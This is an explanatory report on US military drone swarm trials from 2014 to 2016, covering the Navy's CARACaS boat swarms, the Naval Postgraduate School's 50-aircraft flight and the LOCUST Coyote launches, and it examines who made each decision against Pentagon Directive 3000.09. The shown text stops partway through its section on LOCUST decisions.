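# US military drone swarm demonstrations from Perdix and LOCUST to Golden Horde, and what humans decided in them

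## What counts as a swarm and which decisions a human can keep

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles or weapons that adjust to one another while carrying out a shared task. Since 2014, the US Navy, Air Force, Army and Marine Corps, along with the Defense Department's research agencies, have demonstrated swarms of uncrewed boats, small aircraft fired from tubes, and bombs that exchange data as they fall, as well as the 103 Perdix drones that fighter jets released in October 2016. Many of these swarms carried no weapons. The appeal in each case was that one person, or a few, might direct a large group without steering each member. How much those people still decided varied from trial to trial.

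A drone swarm is a group of drones that can divide work and respond to events without a person directing each one, an ability called collective autonomy. Twenty drones flown by twenty pilots are not a swarm, because any coordination happens between the pilots, over the radio. A drone light show comes closer, since nobody steers the drones during the performance, but each drone typically follows a path that designers computed beforehand. If one fails, the rest fly on as planned. In a swarm, the nearby drones would react to the loss, for example by widening their spacing or taking over the search lane that the lost drone was covering.

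The line between a swarm and a centrally directed multi-robot system is much less clear. In a centrally directed system, one computer, usually on the ground, works out what each robot should do and sends the orders, so the robots respond to that computer and not to each other. Roboticists and soldiers also use the word "swarm" differently. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes RISE, a system that the defence company Northrop Grumman built for OFFSET, a swarm programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The paper notes that in the robotics literature a swarm typically means identical, biologically inspired robots that communicate through pheromone-like signals or other simple means. By that standard, RISE's mix of aircraft and ground vehicles is "more accurately" a multi-robot system, though the paper uses both names for it. Military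 usage is looser, and a group can count as a swarm even if much of its coordination runs through one computer.

The difference matters most when radio links fail. CCAST, the system of another OFFSET team, sent all traffic through central access points, much as a home router does. Two drones flying side by side could not exchange positions directly. Each needed a live connection to the access point, which is not always possible among buildings. Taranta and colleagues report that the CCAST team found this raised the risk of collisions. RISE instead used a mesh network, in which vehicles can pass messages straight to each other. A single computer can still send every order over a mesh, so using one does not by itself make a group self-directing.

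### Why the services wanted swarms

Cheap hardware was part of the reason. It lets a unit afford many small drones and lets commanders accept losing some (the Pentagon calls such drones "attritable"). A group can also continue a mission after losses that would end one flown by a single aircraft. Taranta and colleagues cite a 2005 report for the RAND think tank in which S. J. A. Edwards forecast a central role for swarming in future operations where heavy forces are not available.

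But a hundred cheap drones are of little use if they need a hundred pilots. The RISE team puts the conventional ratio at one soldier to one platform, and the swarm's at one to 150 or more. Researchers on human-robot teams have a simple measure for what this takes, which they call fan-out: the number of similar robots that one operator can handle at a time. If IT is the time an operator spends on a robot at each turn, and NT is the time the robot can then go unattended before its performance drops too far, then

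fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT.

If a robot needs ten seconds of an operator's attention and can then operate alone for ninety, one person can control ten such robots, a fan-out of ten. To reach 150 with the same ten seconds of attention, each robot would have to operate alone for almost 25 minutes, which would be hard for a small drone among buildings.

The other way to limit the operator's workload is to command the robots as a group. When robots work independently, the operator's effort grows in proportion to their number. It grows faster when the robots must coordinate closely and the operator does the coordinating. For example, if two vehicles are pushing the corners of one box, the operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight. An order to the whole group is meant to keep the effort from growing with the number of robots, provided the vehicles can work out the details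 among themselves.

Taranta and colleagues go further and suggest that a swarm may raise mission effectiveness "by several orders of magnitude". The ratio of 150 vehicles per operator does not support that, because it is only a little over two orders of magnitude and does not measure missions accomplished. It also leaves out anyone who launches, charges or repairs the vehicles.

### Four ways to give a swarm its orders

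A command concept is the way a person directs the group. Four of them cover most of what the services have tried.

- With a fixed plan, people set the routes and timings before launch. Example: "Fly these twelve routes, starting at 09:00."
- With a choice of plays, an operator switches on group behaviours that someone prepared earlier. Example: "Surround building 4."
- With a stated goal, the operator specifies a result in terms the software already has, and the software works out the steps. Example: "Keep one camera on this bridge until noon."
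- With spoken or written intent, a commander uses ordinary language. Example: "Warn me before anyone crosses from the east bank."

A group of drones on a fixed plan can still be a swarm if its members adjust to each other, for instance to keep their distance or cover for a loss. If they only follow the plan without adjusting to each other, as in a drone light show, they are not a swarm.

The idea of a play comes from sport, and the RISE designers took their inspiration from earlier "playbook" software. OFFSET called a play a "tactic" and arranged the software under it in layers. The operator turns the aims of the mission into tactics. Each tactic breaks down into primitives, which are simpler robot behaviours, and these use algorithms that drive the hardware. The RISE team wanted operators to be able to build new tactics without programming robots. So a play involves at least two human decisions,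 one when somebody writes it, perhaps months earlier, and one when somebody chooses it on the day. Software can also start a play under preset conditions, and then whoever set those conditions made the second decision in advance.

Stating intent leaves more to the software than stating a goal does. An operator who states a goal picks from terms with a fixed meaning, such as a marked bridge or an end time. A commander who states intent uses ordinary language, which the software must first interpret. This software, called an orchestrator, turns the intent into orders for a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. If the commander says "anyone", for example, the orchestrator must determine whether that includes a farmer on a bicycle. A person would ask or would already know, but the commander may never learn which interpretation the orchestrator used.

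People choose the targets if a fixed plan lists them all in advance, but not if the plan sends weapons to search an area and attack what their sensors find there. In both cases, the person does nothing during the flight.

### Six decisions

For that reason it helps to take any trial apart into separate decisions, and to ask of each who made it and when.

1. Mission: who decided that the group should go, and for what purpose?
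2. Area and limits: who drew the boundaries, set the time allowed, and ruled things out?
3. Task allocation: who decided which member of the group does which job?
4. Target: who picked the particular thing to attack or, in an unarmed trial, to follow or inspect?
5. Weapon release: who gave the final go-ahead to fire, drop or dive?
6. Recall: who could call the group off, and would the order have arrived in time?

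Swarms are meant to relieve people of task allocation, so the fact that a machine did it should not in itself cause alarm. But allocating tasks can also involve choosing targets. If an operator has approved four trucks as targets and software works out which drone goes to which truck, people chose the targets. If the operator has approved a search of the valley and software assigns a drone to each truck it detects, the software is choosing targets as it allocates tasks.

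A person may make a decision outright, approve a suggestion from the software, or only have the power to stop what the software has begun. A choice made at a desk the day before also differs from the same choice made over live video, because the situation may have changed. Trials with unarmed drones involve no decision to release a weapon, so observers can learn a good deal from them about task allocation but almost nothing about human command over force.

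### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's own rules, set out in Directive 3000.09, focus on the target. The department first issued the directive in November 2012, before any of these trials, and reissued it on 25 January 2023. In its best-known phrase, the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase appears in both the original version (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*, 2012) and the current one (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). The core of the policy did not change in 2023, according to the department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

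Under the 2023 text, a weapon is autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can pick targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". The category includes operator-supervised weapons, which need no further input to carry out an engagement but allow a person to step in and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

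The second category, semi-autonomous weapons, is broader than its name suggests. These weapons may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, home in on them, and time the shot, but the operator must select the targets. An official who promises "a human in the loop" may therefore be describing a weapon whose software decides when to fire.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The Department of Defense gives as examples a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla of vessels. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a type, such as one model of tank. The directive's glossary explicitly excludes broad classes, although Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) treats that exclusion as something the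 examples only suggest. The article is more convincing on a case that the glossary leaves open. A brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted from the air twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. The operator selected the formation, but it no longer exists, and a tank found alone in a wood may not have belonged to it. Weapons that reassign targets among themselves in flight raise a similar difficulty.

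The same hardware can also be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how it is used. The drone maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission while an operator supervises. Yet in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each engagement, and a weapon used that way is semi-autonomous. Both uses are possible because the directive classifies a weapon by what it is intended to do. For some homing missiles, the classification relies on procedure, and crews must fire so that, as far as possible, only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

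Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters in 2023 that it does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported. An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised defensive ones, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. Research demonstrations mostly fall outside the procedure, because formal development starts only after early design work, "fielding" excludes tests and experiments, and the directive does not cover unarmed platforms. If a swarm trial went ahead without a senior review, that is not evidence that anyone broke the rules or judged the system acceptable as a weapon.

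Under the directive, a weapon should also finish its engagements within the time and area that its commanders intended, and otherwise break off or get fresh input from an operator. The AI principles that the department has written into the policy require a way to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. But there is no agreed measure of how much human judgment is "appropriate", and Just Security notes that the standard does not require operators to be in constant control. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level varies with the situation. That reason is defensible, but the vagueness means that an assurance of "appropriate" judgment conveys very little about a given trial without details of who chose the target and when.

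The text may change soon or may have changed already. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text was last updated in January 2023, which rules out a revision in 2025. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July. Searches in early December found no new version, though one may exist.

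In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgment rule and the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require that operators can supervise and stop a system, and that the system keeps records of its target selection data and logic. The records might prove the most useful part, because an outsider could, at least in principle, use them to check who or what had picked a target instead of relying on an announcement.

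*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a broader definition under which the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone that delivers the explosive. If the Pentagon took that view, an orchestrator that chose targets for a group of armed drones could need its own review, even if every drone were semi-autonomous.

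## Navy boat swarms on the James River and Chesapeake Bay, 2014–2016

In August 2014 a group of uncrewed boats escorted a ship along the James River in Virginia and surrounded another boat that came too close. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which runs the US Navy's science and technology programmes and soon afterwards launched the LOCUST drones, organised the trial. It held a second trial on the lower Chesapeake Bay in autumn 2016, with fewer boats and better software. A person had decided which vessel was suspicious in the first trial, but the boats decided this themselves in the second. Nobody fired a weapon in either trial.

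### CARACaS

Both trials used the CARACaS software, short for Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed it from software for Mars rovers, and Breaking Defense (2014) traced its origins to work on construction robots far from Earth. JPL's *Autonomy and Perception for Uncrewed Sea Surface Vehicles* explains that rovers and patrol boats both have to rely on their own sensors and decisions, with only occasional input from distant operators.

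For the trials, ONR fitted kits to boats the Navy already owned, including 11-metre rigid-hull inflatables and a 27-foot harbour security boat. Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, then the head of ONR, put the cost of converting a boat at several thousand dollars, according to Defense One's *Navy puts autonomous 'swarmboats' into action* (2014). The programme's biggest expense, however, was developing the algorithms, as *Inside the Navy's Secret Swarm Robot Experiment* (Tucker, 2014) reported. Klunder also said that ONR had put the 2014 demonstration together in nine months. By then, ONR had been working on CARACaS for about a decade, based on the 13 years that the technology site Motherboard reported in late 2016.

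A boat running CARACaS detects other vessels with an ordinary 360-degree radar and with daylight and infrared cameras. The boats share what they detect by radio, so each can track vessels that only another boat can see. The hard part is recognising when two boats are looking at the same vessel from different angles. If the software gets this wrong, it counts one intruder as two, as Breaking Defense's *Swarm 2* explains.

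Each boat uses that picture to plan a route to wherever it needs to be, and plans again when the picture changes. It steers around hazards and follows the international rules for preventing collisions, which require, for example, a motor vessel to give way to another crossing from its right.

Where a boat needs to be depends on which behaviour, or play, is active. The 2014 software had two plays, escorting a friendly ship and attacking a threat. On the river, the boats "attacked" by surrounding the threat. A person ordered the switch from one play to the other.

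### The James River, August 2014

In the two-week trial, ONR's research ship, the *Relentless*, stood in for an aircraft carrier or other valuable ship passing through a narrow strait such as Hormuz, with up to 13 uncrewed boats around it. The crew of a helicopter overhead pointed out a boat driven by a human tester, which Popular Science's *Navy Demonstrates Swarm Of Armed Robot Boats* calls a "contact of interest". The sailor supervising the swarm ordered some of the uncrewed boats to stop it. They plotted their own courses, avoided other traffic on the river and blocked the intruder's path, with lights flashing and loudspeakers blaring, while the *Relentless* moved away.

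The Office of Naval Research's *The Future Is Now* (2014) states that as many as 13 boats took part "using either autonomous or remote control", but does not give the split. Much of the coverage gave the impression that all 13 were autonomous. Press accounts conflict on how the boats were divided. Breaking Defense reported that the five most autonomous boats went after the intruder while the other eight stayed with the ship. De Luce's AFP report, *US Navy to deploy armed, robotic patrol boats* (2014), said that five boats guarded the ship and eight investigated.

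The Navy's photo captions help to explain the conflict. One, which Federal News Network (2015) reproduced, describes eight "high-speed maneuvering surface targets" moving to blocking positions on 14 August. The Navy normally uses these boats to play the enemy in exercises. A picture from the day before, on the site of the military publisher NDU Press, shows four of them, and its caption calls them "remotely operated". Naval Technology, a trade publication, described five uncrewed boats working together in a fleet that also included crewed and remote-controlled vessels. Most likely, the swarm in the strict sense was five boats running autonomously, while people steered the eight target boats by remote control, though the jobs may have changed from run to run.

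That also affects the claim about staffing. Klunder told reporters that a manoeuvre that had needed 40 people now needed one, and Popular Science wrote that a single sailor controlled all 13 boats. The figure of 40 is reasonable, since De Luce gives a normal crew of three or four per boat. The figure of one is harder to accept. Klunder said one sailor was "overseeing the event", which is not the same as steering every boat. The target boats ordinarily need one remote operator each, according to JPL's *Fast Formation Control for Multiple Autonomous Seaborne Test Vehicles*. If the eight boats on the James River ran in the usual way, about nine people were at the controls. That would still be far fewer than 40, but most of the reduction would come from remote control, which was not new.

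The five autonomous boats shared one picture of the situation, but each decided for itself how to respond. Because they all ran the same program, they tended to make the same decision, so one threatening vessel could draw away the whole group and leave the ship open to a second.

### The Chesapeake Bay, autumn 2016

ONR ran the second trial, Swarm II, between 6 September and 3 October 2016. Four boats patrolled an area about the size of a harbour. The 2014 trial used 13 boats, but if only five of them were autonomous, the swarm shrank by just one boat.

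This time the boats could divide the work. When an unknown vessel entered the area, the group selected one boat to approach it and classify it as harmless or suspicious. That boat sent the classification to the others, which could help track and trail the vessel or keep patrolling. In some runs ONR sent in two intruders. The group assigned one boat to shadow the first intruder and another to go after the second when it arrived, while two stayed on patrol. Robert Brizzolara, who managed the programme at ONR, told reporters that boats with the 2014 software might all have chased the first intruder.

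Wolf, Rahmani and colleagues (2017), the JPL engineers who developed the new software, write that the boats kept a shared model of the area, which changed whenever a vessel appeared or left or one of the boats developed a fault. After each change, CARACaS made a new list of tasks and divided them among the boats again. In 2014 a person had to tell the group that there was something to intercept, whereas in 2016 the software used the model to identify the task as well as to assign it.

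The boats' behaviours were also different now: patrol, classify, track and trail. Programmers could add more to a library without rebuilding the system. The boats could now classify vessels from camera images, which is difficult at sea because waves move both the camera and its subject, and rain or haze blurs the view. Brizzolara's team tried recognition software from other projects and eventually had to adapt an approach to boats. Brizzolara said that it "works very well", but the Office of Naval Research's announcement of the trial, *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016), gives no error rate to support this, nor the number of runs.

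The test was also easier than a real harbour would be. Motherboard reported that researchers had loaded the boats beforehand with images of the "enemy" vessels, so the boats had to recognise a known type of craft rather than work out a stranger's intent. ONR planned to have them judge intent too, for instance by how close a vessel came to a port or ship, but it did not demonstrate this in 2016, according to Defense One's *The US Navy’s Autonomous Swarm Boats Can Now Decide What to Attack* (2016). ONR promoted the boats as an answer to the October 2000 attack on the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen, in which a small boat full of explosives came alongside and killed 17 sailors. Klunder said in 2014 that the boats on the James River would have prevented it. Stopping such an attack could require judging intent, because a small boat in a busy harbour may not resemble any stored image of an enemy vessel.

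### Who decided what

| Decision | James River, 2014 | Chesapeake Bay, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | ONR set the escort task, and a sailor ordered the interception | ONR set the patrol task |
| Area and limits | ONR chose the river and the scenario in advance | ONR chose the patrol area in advance |
| Task allocation | A sailor chose which boats would intercept, and each boat planned its own course | Software divided the tasks and revised them as vessels came and went |
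| Target | A helicopter crew pointed out the intruder and a sailor ordered the boats to stop it | Software labelled vessels using images that people had loaded, and a supervisor could overrule it |
| Weapon release | Nobody fired, and ONR said that a sailor would have to initiate any fire | The boats had no guns and no attack behaviour |
| Recall | Operators could stop a boat over two separate links, and a boat that lost contact stopped by itself | Researchers at remote stations could step in |

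Klunder said the 2014 boats carried .50-calibre machine guns and a high-powered microwave weapon, along with lights and loudspeakers. None of the weapons was live, according to Breaking Defense. Klunder told reporters that "there is always a human in the loop" for designating a target and for destroying it. A human had designated the target on the river, but the statement about destroying one was a promise about the future. ONR's spokesman, Peter Vietti, told Breaking Defense that in this demonstration ONR "did not study the specifics" of how human control would work under rules of engagement, and that further operational details were classified.

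ONR also described the person who would fire in two ways, as a sailor supervising the mission in its announcement and as a sailor operating a boat remotely in Klunder's briefing, as Defense One reported it. One supervisor cannot aim the machine guns on a dozen boats, so the boats would have to aim the guns once the supervisor had approved a target. If a sailor instead takes over each boat to shoot, people control every burst, but the Navy again needs a gunner for each boat that is firing and loses part of the saving in crew.

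Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense in 2014 that a person probably need not decide whether a boat turns left or right to reach its target, but must decide what to strike. By that standard, a person made the important decision in the 2014 trial but not in the 2016 trial, where the only consequence of a wrong label was that a robot boat would follow someone in the bay.

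JPL claimed in *USV Swarm II Demo, 2016* (2016) that the new software was "eliminating the need for an operator in the loop". Wolf and colleagues explain more precisely that nobody had to assign tasks to the boats during the mission, but a supervisor could still monitor it and deal with exceptions. The supervisor could also mark a vessel as friend or foe by hand, and only had to watch as long as the boats made no mistakes.

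ONR had not loaded an attack behaviour for the trial, so Defense One exaggerated when it said in a headline that the boats could decide what to attack. Breaking Defense reported that an "enemy" label could have triggered such a behaviour if one had been loaded. If the boats had also carried live guns and needed no further approval from a person to fire, the system would have been an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, even with a supervisor watching.

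The Navy would also have had to change how the boats stopped before using them in combat. In 2014 a boat that lost its radio link went "dead in the water", a sensible precaution on a river with civilian traffic. In a war, as Breaking Defense pointed out, an enemy could jam the link, and the ship would then lose its escort just when it needed one. ONR designed the boats to work with very little radio traffic, but nobody could recall a boat that kept going with no link at all.

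### What became of the software

Klunder expected the Navy to be using the boats within a year. Two years later ONR was still demonstrating them, and its spokesman told Defense One only that the Navy was "very interested".

The best-documented later use of CARACaS was on the Navy's target boats, the same type that people had apparently steered by remote control in 2014. *Swarms of Pirates* (Vander Hook, Seto and colleagues, 2022) describes how JPL and the Navy's target branch at Port Hueneme, California, built a new system on CARACaS so that one person could direct a group of these boats. The boats simulate a swarm of fast attackers for Navy crews to practise against, sometimes with live fire. In the 2018 tests, four of them ran at up to 25 knots. A year later the system won a head-to-head contest with no hazardous manoeuvres under autonomous control, and the Navy had chosen it for use by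 the time the project ended in December 2020. The rival team did not share its data, so outsiders cannot tell how close the contest was.

The target boats decide less than the boats on the Chesapeake Bay did, because they do not look for intruders or judge who is hostile. An operator sets the formation, speed and direction. The software creates a "virtual leader", an imaginary boat that follows those orders, and each real boat holds a set position relative to it. When the operator calls for a new formation, the software assigns each boat a place. The boats transmit to each other only their operating mode, position and velocity, between three and ten times a second, so each has to estimate where the others are heading. The Navy had kept the part of CARACaS that reduces the number of drivers needed, and the long-term aim was a fully autonomous "red team", the side that plays the enemy.

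Breaking Defense reported in 2016 that parts of CARACaS also went into the Sea Hunter, a 132-foot uncrewed trimaran that DARPA developed to track submarines. The ship took part in the RIMPAC naval exercise in 2026 with autonomy software from the defence company Leidos, according to Seapower Magazine's *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026). It is unclear how much of JPL's code remains in that software.

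The Navy has turned to a different package, the Autonomy Baseline Library, for its newer small boats. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Rapidly Fielding Autonomous Systems at Sea* (2024) credits the software to that laboratory, two Navy centres and industry partners, and reports that Navy operators used it to command four boats in an exercise off San Diego. The Navy has since run eight small boats on Leviathan, a larger suite that includes the library and target-recognition software, according to Defence Blog's *US Navy tests drone boat swarm*. Like CARACaS, Leviathan is meant to let one operator manage several boats, but there is no public evidence that the two share any code.

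## Fifty aircraft at Camp Roberts and the LOCUST launches, 2015 onward

On 27 August 2015, a team from the Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 small uncrewed aircraft at once over Camp Roberts, a military base in California. Two people controlled them. About a year later, the Office of Naval Research launched 33 Coyote drones from a ship in the Gulf of Mexico as part of its Low-Cost UAV (uncrewed aerial vehicle) Swarming Technology program, or LOCUST.

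The school's team published a technical paper with launch times and radio measurements. The public evidence on LOCUST is mostly press releases, budget documents and officials' remarks to reporters, so it is much harder to tell how much the Coyotes did autonomously.

### How the fifty aircraft flew together

The school's robotics laboratory, ARSENL, built up to the flight in steps. It flew 12 aircraft together in April 2015 and 20 on 15 May, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *ARSENL Breaks Previous Records, Flies 20 Autonomous UAVs*, and reached 30 in July. The aircraft was the Zephyr II, a foam model with a 1.45-metre wingspan that weighed 2.5 kilograms and cruised at about 65 kilometres an hour. The team bought almost all the parts from hobby suppliers and aimed to spend no more than $1,000 on each aircraft, excluding labour, according to *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation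 for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016).

Each Zephyr carried a hobby autopilot that kept it flying and a second computer, about as powerful as a smartphone, that ran the swarm software. The second computer steered by moving the point the autopilot was flying towards. If it found two conflicting behaviours active at once, it shut them down and sent the aircraft to circle somewhere safe.

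The aircraft communicated over Wi-Fi. Each one broadcast its position to all the others ten times a second and reported on its own health twice a second. Each aircraft used these messages to keep its own record of where the others were, and estimated their movements between updates. The operators sent orders over the same network, usually to many aircraft at once, and the aircraft then had to divide the tasks among themselves. Each aircraft also had two more radios for debugging and emergencies, one of which let a person on the ground fly it by hand.

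Before take-off, the team divided the aircraft into two groups of 25. Each group had its own column of sky, with the aircraft stacked 15 metres apart, so a full column was about 360 metres tall. A software boundary was meant to keep stray aircraft inside the flight area. After launch, each aircraft flew to its column and circled there until it received an order.

The aircraft then performed a behaviour called "leader-follower". Each aircraft used its own data on the group to identify the highest member and followed it, while staying at its own height. No aircraft announced who the leader was, so they all followed the same one only if their data matched. This is why Chung and colleagues write that the method "ideally" produces a single leader. The mission plan had already assigned every aircraft its height, so people had in effect picked the likely leader before the flight. The software let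 the other aircraft choose a new leader if the first one dropped out.

The paper reports 50 aircraft in the air at once, but its formation measurements come from a stretch of the flight in which 20 aircraft were following a leader. The radio data suggest that coordinating all 50 would have been harder. While all the aircraft were still on the ground, each typically received six to ten of the ten position messages that another sent every second. Once the first 25 were airborne, they received almost nothing from those still waiting to launch. With all 50 in the air, messages passed between the two columns of aircraft at a lower rate than within each column. That was enough for aircraft to follow a neighbour in their own column, but a task that needed both columns to share one accurate picture would have been more demanding.

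Launching all 50 aircraft took just over 28 minutes. The team had built a robotic launcher that could launch an aircraft nearly every three seconds, but the average gap on the day was 33.5 seconds. A Zephyr's batteries lasted about 50 minutes, so the first aircraft had used more than half of its flying time before the last one took off, and it still needed enough power to wait its turn to land. All 50 were airborne together for 9 minutes and 45 seconds.

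### Two operators and a ground crew

Chung's team knew from earlier trials that an operator with conventional control software became overloaded at five or six aircraft. The usual solution is to divide the fleet among more operators. At five to ten aircraft each, a fleet of 50 needs five to ten operators.

The team instead divided the work by type. A "swarm operator" chose the group's behaviours and switched them on, while a "swarm monitor" watched the health of all the aircraft. Chung confirmed in the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015) that "two operators" had managed the aircraft's behaviours and health on the day. One person therefore had charge of the group's behaviour, but not sole control of the 50 aircraft. The monitor was needed too, because the fifth aircraft to take off began to behave strangely and somebody had to take it out of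 its column and land it by hand. The crew launched a 51st to make up the number.

The flight needed many other people as well:

- Pre-flight technicians at three stations inspected the airframes, tested the control surfaces and radios, calibrated the sensors, and fitted batteries and cameras.
- A launch operator ran the last status checks, and a launch crew sent the aircraft off.
- Somebody had to be ready to fly an aircraft by radio control. Chung and colleagues do not list "safety pilots" as a role, but they describe the radio link for manual flying and the hand-landed aircraft.
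- A recovery crew collected the aircraft from the landing area and switched them off.
- Post-flight technicians looked for damage and decided what needed repair.

The paper gives no headcount, and some people may have done more than one of these jobs. The team had learned from experience to prepare four aircraft for every three it wanted to fly, so the technicians got 68 ready. Each check took less than ten minutes, and the team set aside nearly four hours for the three stations, or almost 12 hours of work across them. The full swarm was in the air for under ten minutes.

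This was already a large improvement. Chung and colleagues calculate that one station taking 20 minutes per aircraft would have needed more than 22 hours to prepare a fleet of that size. The saving came from better checking software and more stations, not from collective autonomy. A swarm needs fewer people at the controls, but the number who check batteries still grows with the number of aircraft, unless the aircraft come ready to fire from a sealed tube, as the Coyotes were meant to.

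### Swarm against swarm

Flying 50 aircraft was a step towards making swarms fight each other. Chung's basic scenario was a battle of 50 against 50, in which a blue team tries to stop a red team from getting past, according to the Military.com article *U.S. Navy Plans to Fly First Drone Swarm This Summer* (2016).

The article explains the Navy's interest through a 2012 study from the school, written by Loc Pham, which simulated an attack on a destroyer by a handful of drones built from hobby parts. The drones arrived from all directions at 155 miles an hour. Because they were so small, the crew detected them only about 15 seconds before impact, too late to use the ship's missiles or main gun. Over several hundred runs with eight drones, an average of 2.8 got through. When the team gave the ship better sensors and more guns, at least one drone still got through every time. The article infers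 that a ship could stop only the first seven or so drones in a much larger swarm. That goes beyond the simulation, which used eight, but the basic problem is plausible because each gun can fire at only one drone at a time.

The Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS ARSENL Advances Team vs Team Swarm Research* describes the school's first reported contest, a version of capture the flag that ARSENL flew at Camp Roberts on 3 November 2016. It matched ten aircraft against ten, far fewer than 50 against 50. A team scored by landing an aircraft close enough to the other side's flag, and defended its own flag by "tagging" attackers in the air. The school planned a match against the Georgia Tech Research Institute for February 2017 and was also supporting a DARPA-funded contest between the US service academies in April.

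In a game of tag, a person or the software has to choose which opponent to chase, which is a harmless version of choosing a target. The school called the test a success but did not publish a score or say who or what made that choice. Chung moved to DARPA and managed the OFFSET programme, which examined how one person could command a large swarm.

### LOCUST goes to sea

ONR contracts had funded the Coyote since long before LOCUST. A small company in Tucson, Arizona, developed the drone and changed owners several times before the missile maker Raytheon acquired it in 2015, according to AINonline's *Raytheon Further Develops Multi-Mission Coyote UAS* (2017). The Coyote fits into the tube from which Navy aircraft drop sonobuoys, the floating microphones used to detect submarines, and its wings unfold after it leaves the tube. It weighs 12 to 14 pounds, or about 6 kilograms, and cruises at 60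 knots, as Defense One's *Day of the LOCUST* (2015) reported.

The programme became public on 14 April 2015, when the Office of Naval Research's *LOCUST* (2015) announced two results from the previous month. ONR had launched Coyotes from tubes at several locations, and in a separate demonstration nine drones had flown in formation without a person steering them. The announcement did not say that the nine were Coyotes or that they had been launched from tubes, so ONR may not yet have shown tube launch and formation flight together. ONR promised to launch 30 drones from a ship in 2016.

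Lee Mastroianni, who managed LOCUST, wanted the swarm to do more than fly in formation. Defense One's *The Navy is Preparing To Launch Swarm Bots Out of Cannons* (2015) quoted him as wanting to tell it, "I need three of you to break off and go kill something", or to send the three on reconnaissance, and then have them rejoin the group. Such an order sets a goal, so the software would choose which three drones went and, if the order is taken literally, would also find the target. But Mastroianni was speaking loosely to a reporter, and it would be unfair to treat his remark as a specification.

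The next large launch was on land, in June 2016, when ONR fired 31 Coyotes from tubes at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in about 40 seconds. The drones then flew a series of formations and manoeuvres, according to *Navy to Demo Swarming Drones at Sea in July* (Hodge Seck, 2016). The trade site UAS Vision reported that an ONR video from the programme shows nine drones launching in nine seconds, with researchers from Georgia Tech helping to direct the flight.

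ONR also launched drones from a ship, as it had promised, but more slowly than it had hoped. In 2015 it planned to have up to 30 in the air within a minute. By July 2016 Rear Admiral Mathias Winter, then the head of ONR, was forecasting 30 within two minutes, after smaller launches of five and ten, in remarks that UAS Vision reprinted. On 25 October, Winter told a conference that 33 Coyotes had recently left the research ship *Sea Fighter* in the Gulf of Mexico in less than three minutes, an average of under 5.5 seconds per drone, according to Defense Daily's *ONR to Integrate Payloads on Swarming UAVs*.

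The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), which explains the service's spending plans to Congress, gives a different figure, crediting ONR with launching 33 drones in 40 seconds. The document most likely combines the number from the ship with the time from Yuma, although ONR may have made another launch that it did not announce. Winter's figure is the better one for the ship because he was describing that event.

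Even a three-minute launch is quick compared with the one at Camp Roberts, which used up more than half of the first aircraft's battery life. ONR had planned flights of 90 minutes, so three minutes would take up very little of the flight time. Launch speed also matters in an attack, since drones that leave minutes apart must wait for each other if they are to arrive together.

Winter said that the drones from the ship formed up, broke off, "engage[d]", came back and landed on shore. The engagement was almost certainly simulated, because ONR did not plan to start fitting payloads to its swarm until the following spring or summer. The drones landed on shore because Mastroianni wanted to reuse them and avoid sending divers into the sea after them. In service they would be disposable, so they had to be cheap. A Coyote cost $15,000 at the time, and ONR hoped to get below $10,000.

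At $15,000 each, 33 Coyotes cost about half a million dollars. The Military.com article from January 2016 compares a swarm of this kind with a single Harpoon anti-ship missile, which costs $1.2 million. The comparison makes the swarm look better than it is, since a Coyote can carry only about four pounds, while a Harpoon is built to cripple a ship. The article argues that a small warhead could still disable a ship by hitting its radar. That may well be true, but the drones would have to find and hit one particular part of a ship, and ONR had not shown them doing anything like that.

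### Who made the decisions

At Camp Roberts, the swarm operator commanded the aircraft by choosing among preprogrammed behaviours, called plays. Programmers wrote the leader-follower behaviour, for example, and the operator decided when to use it.

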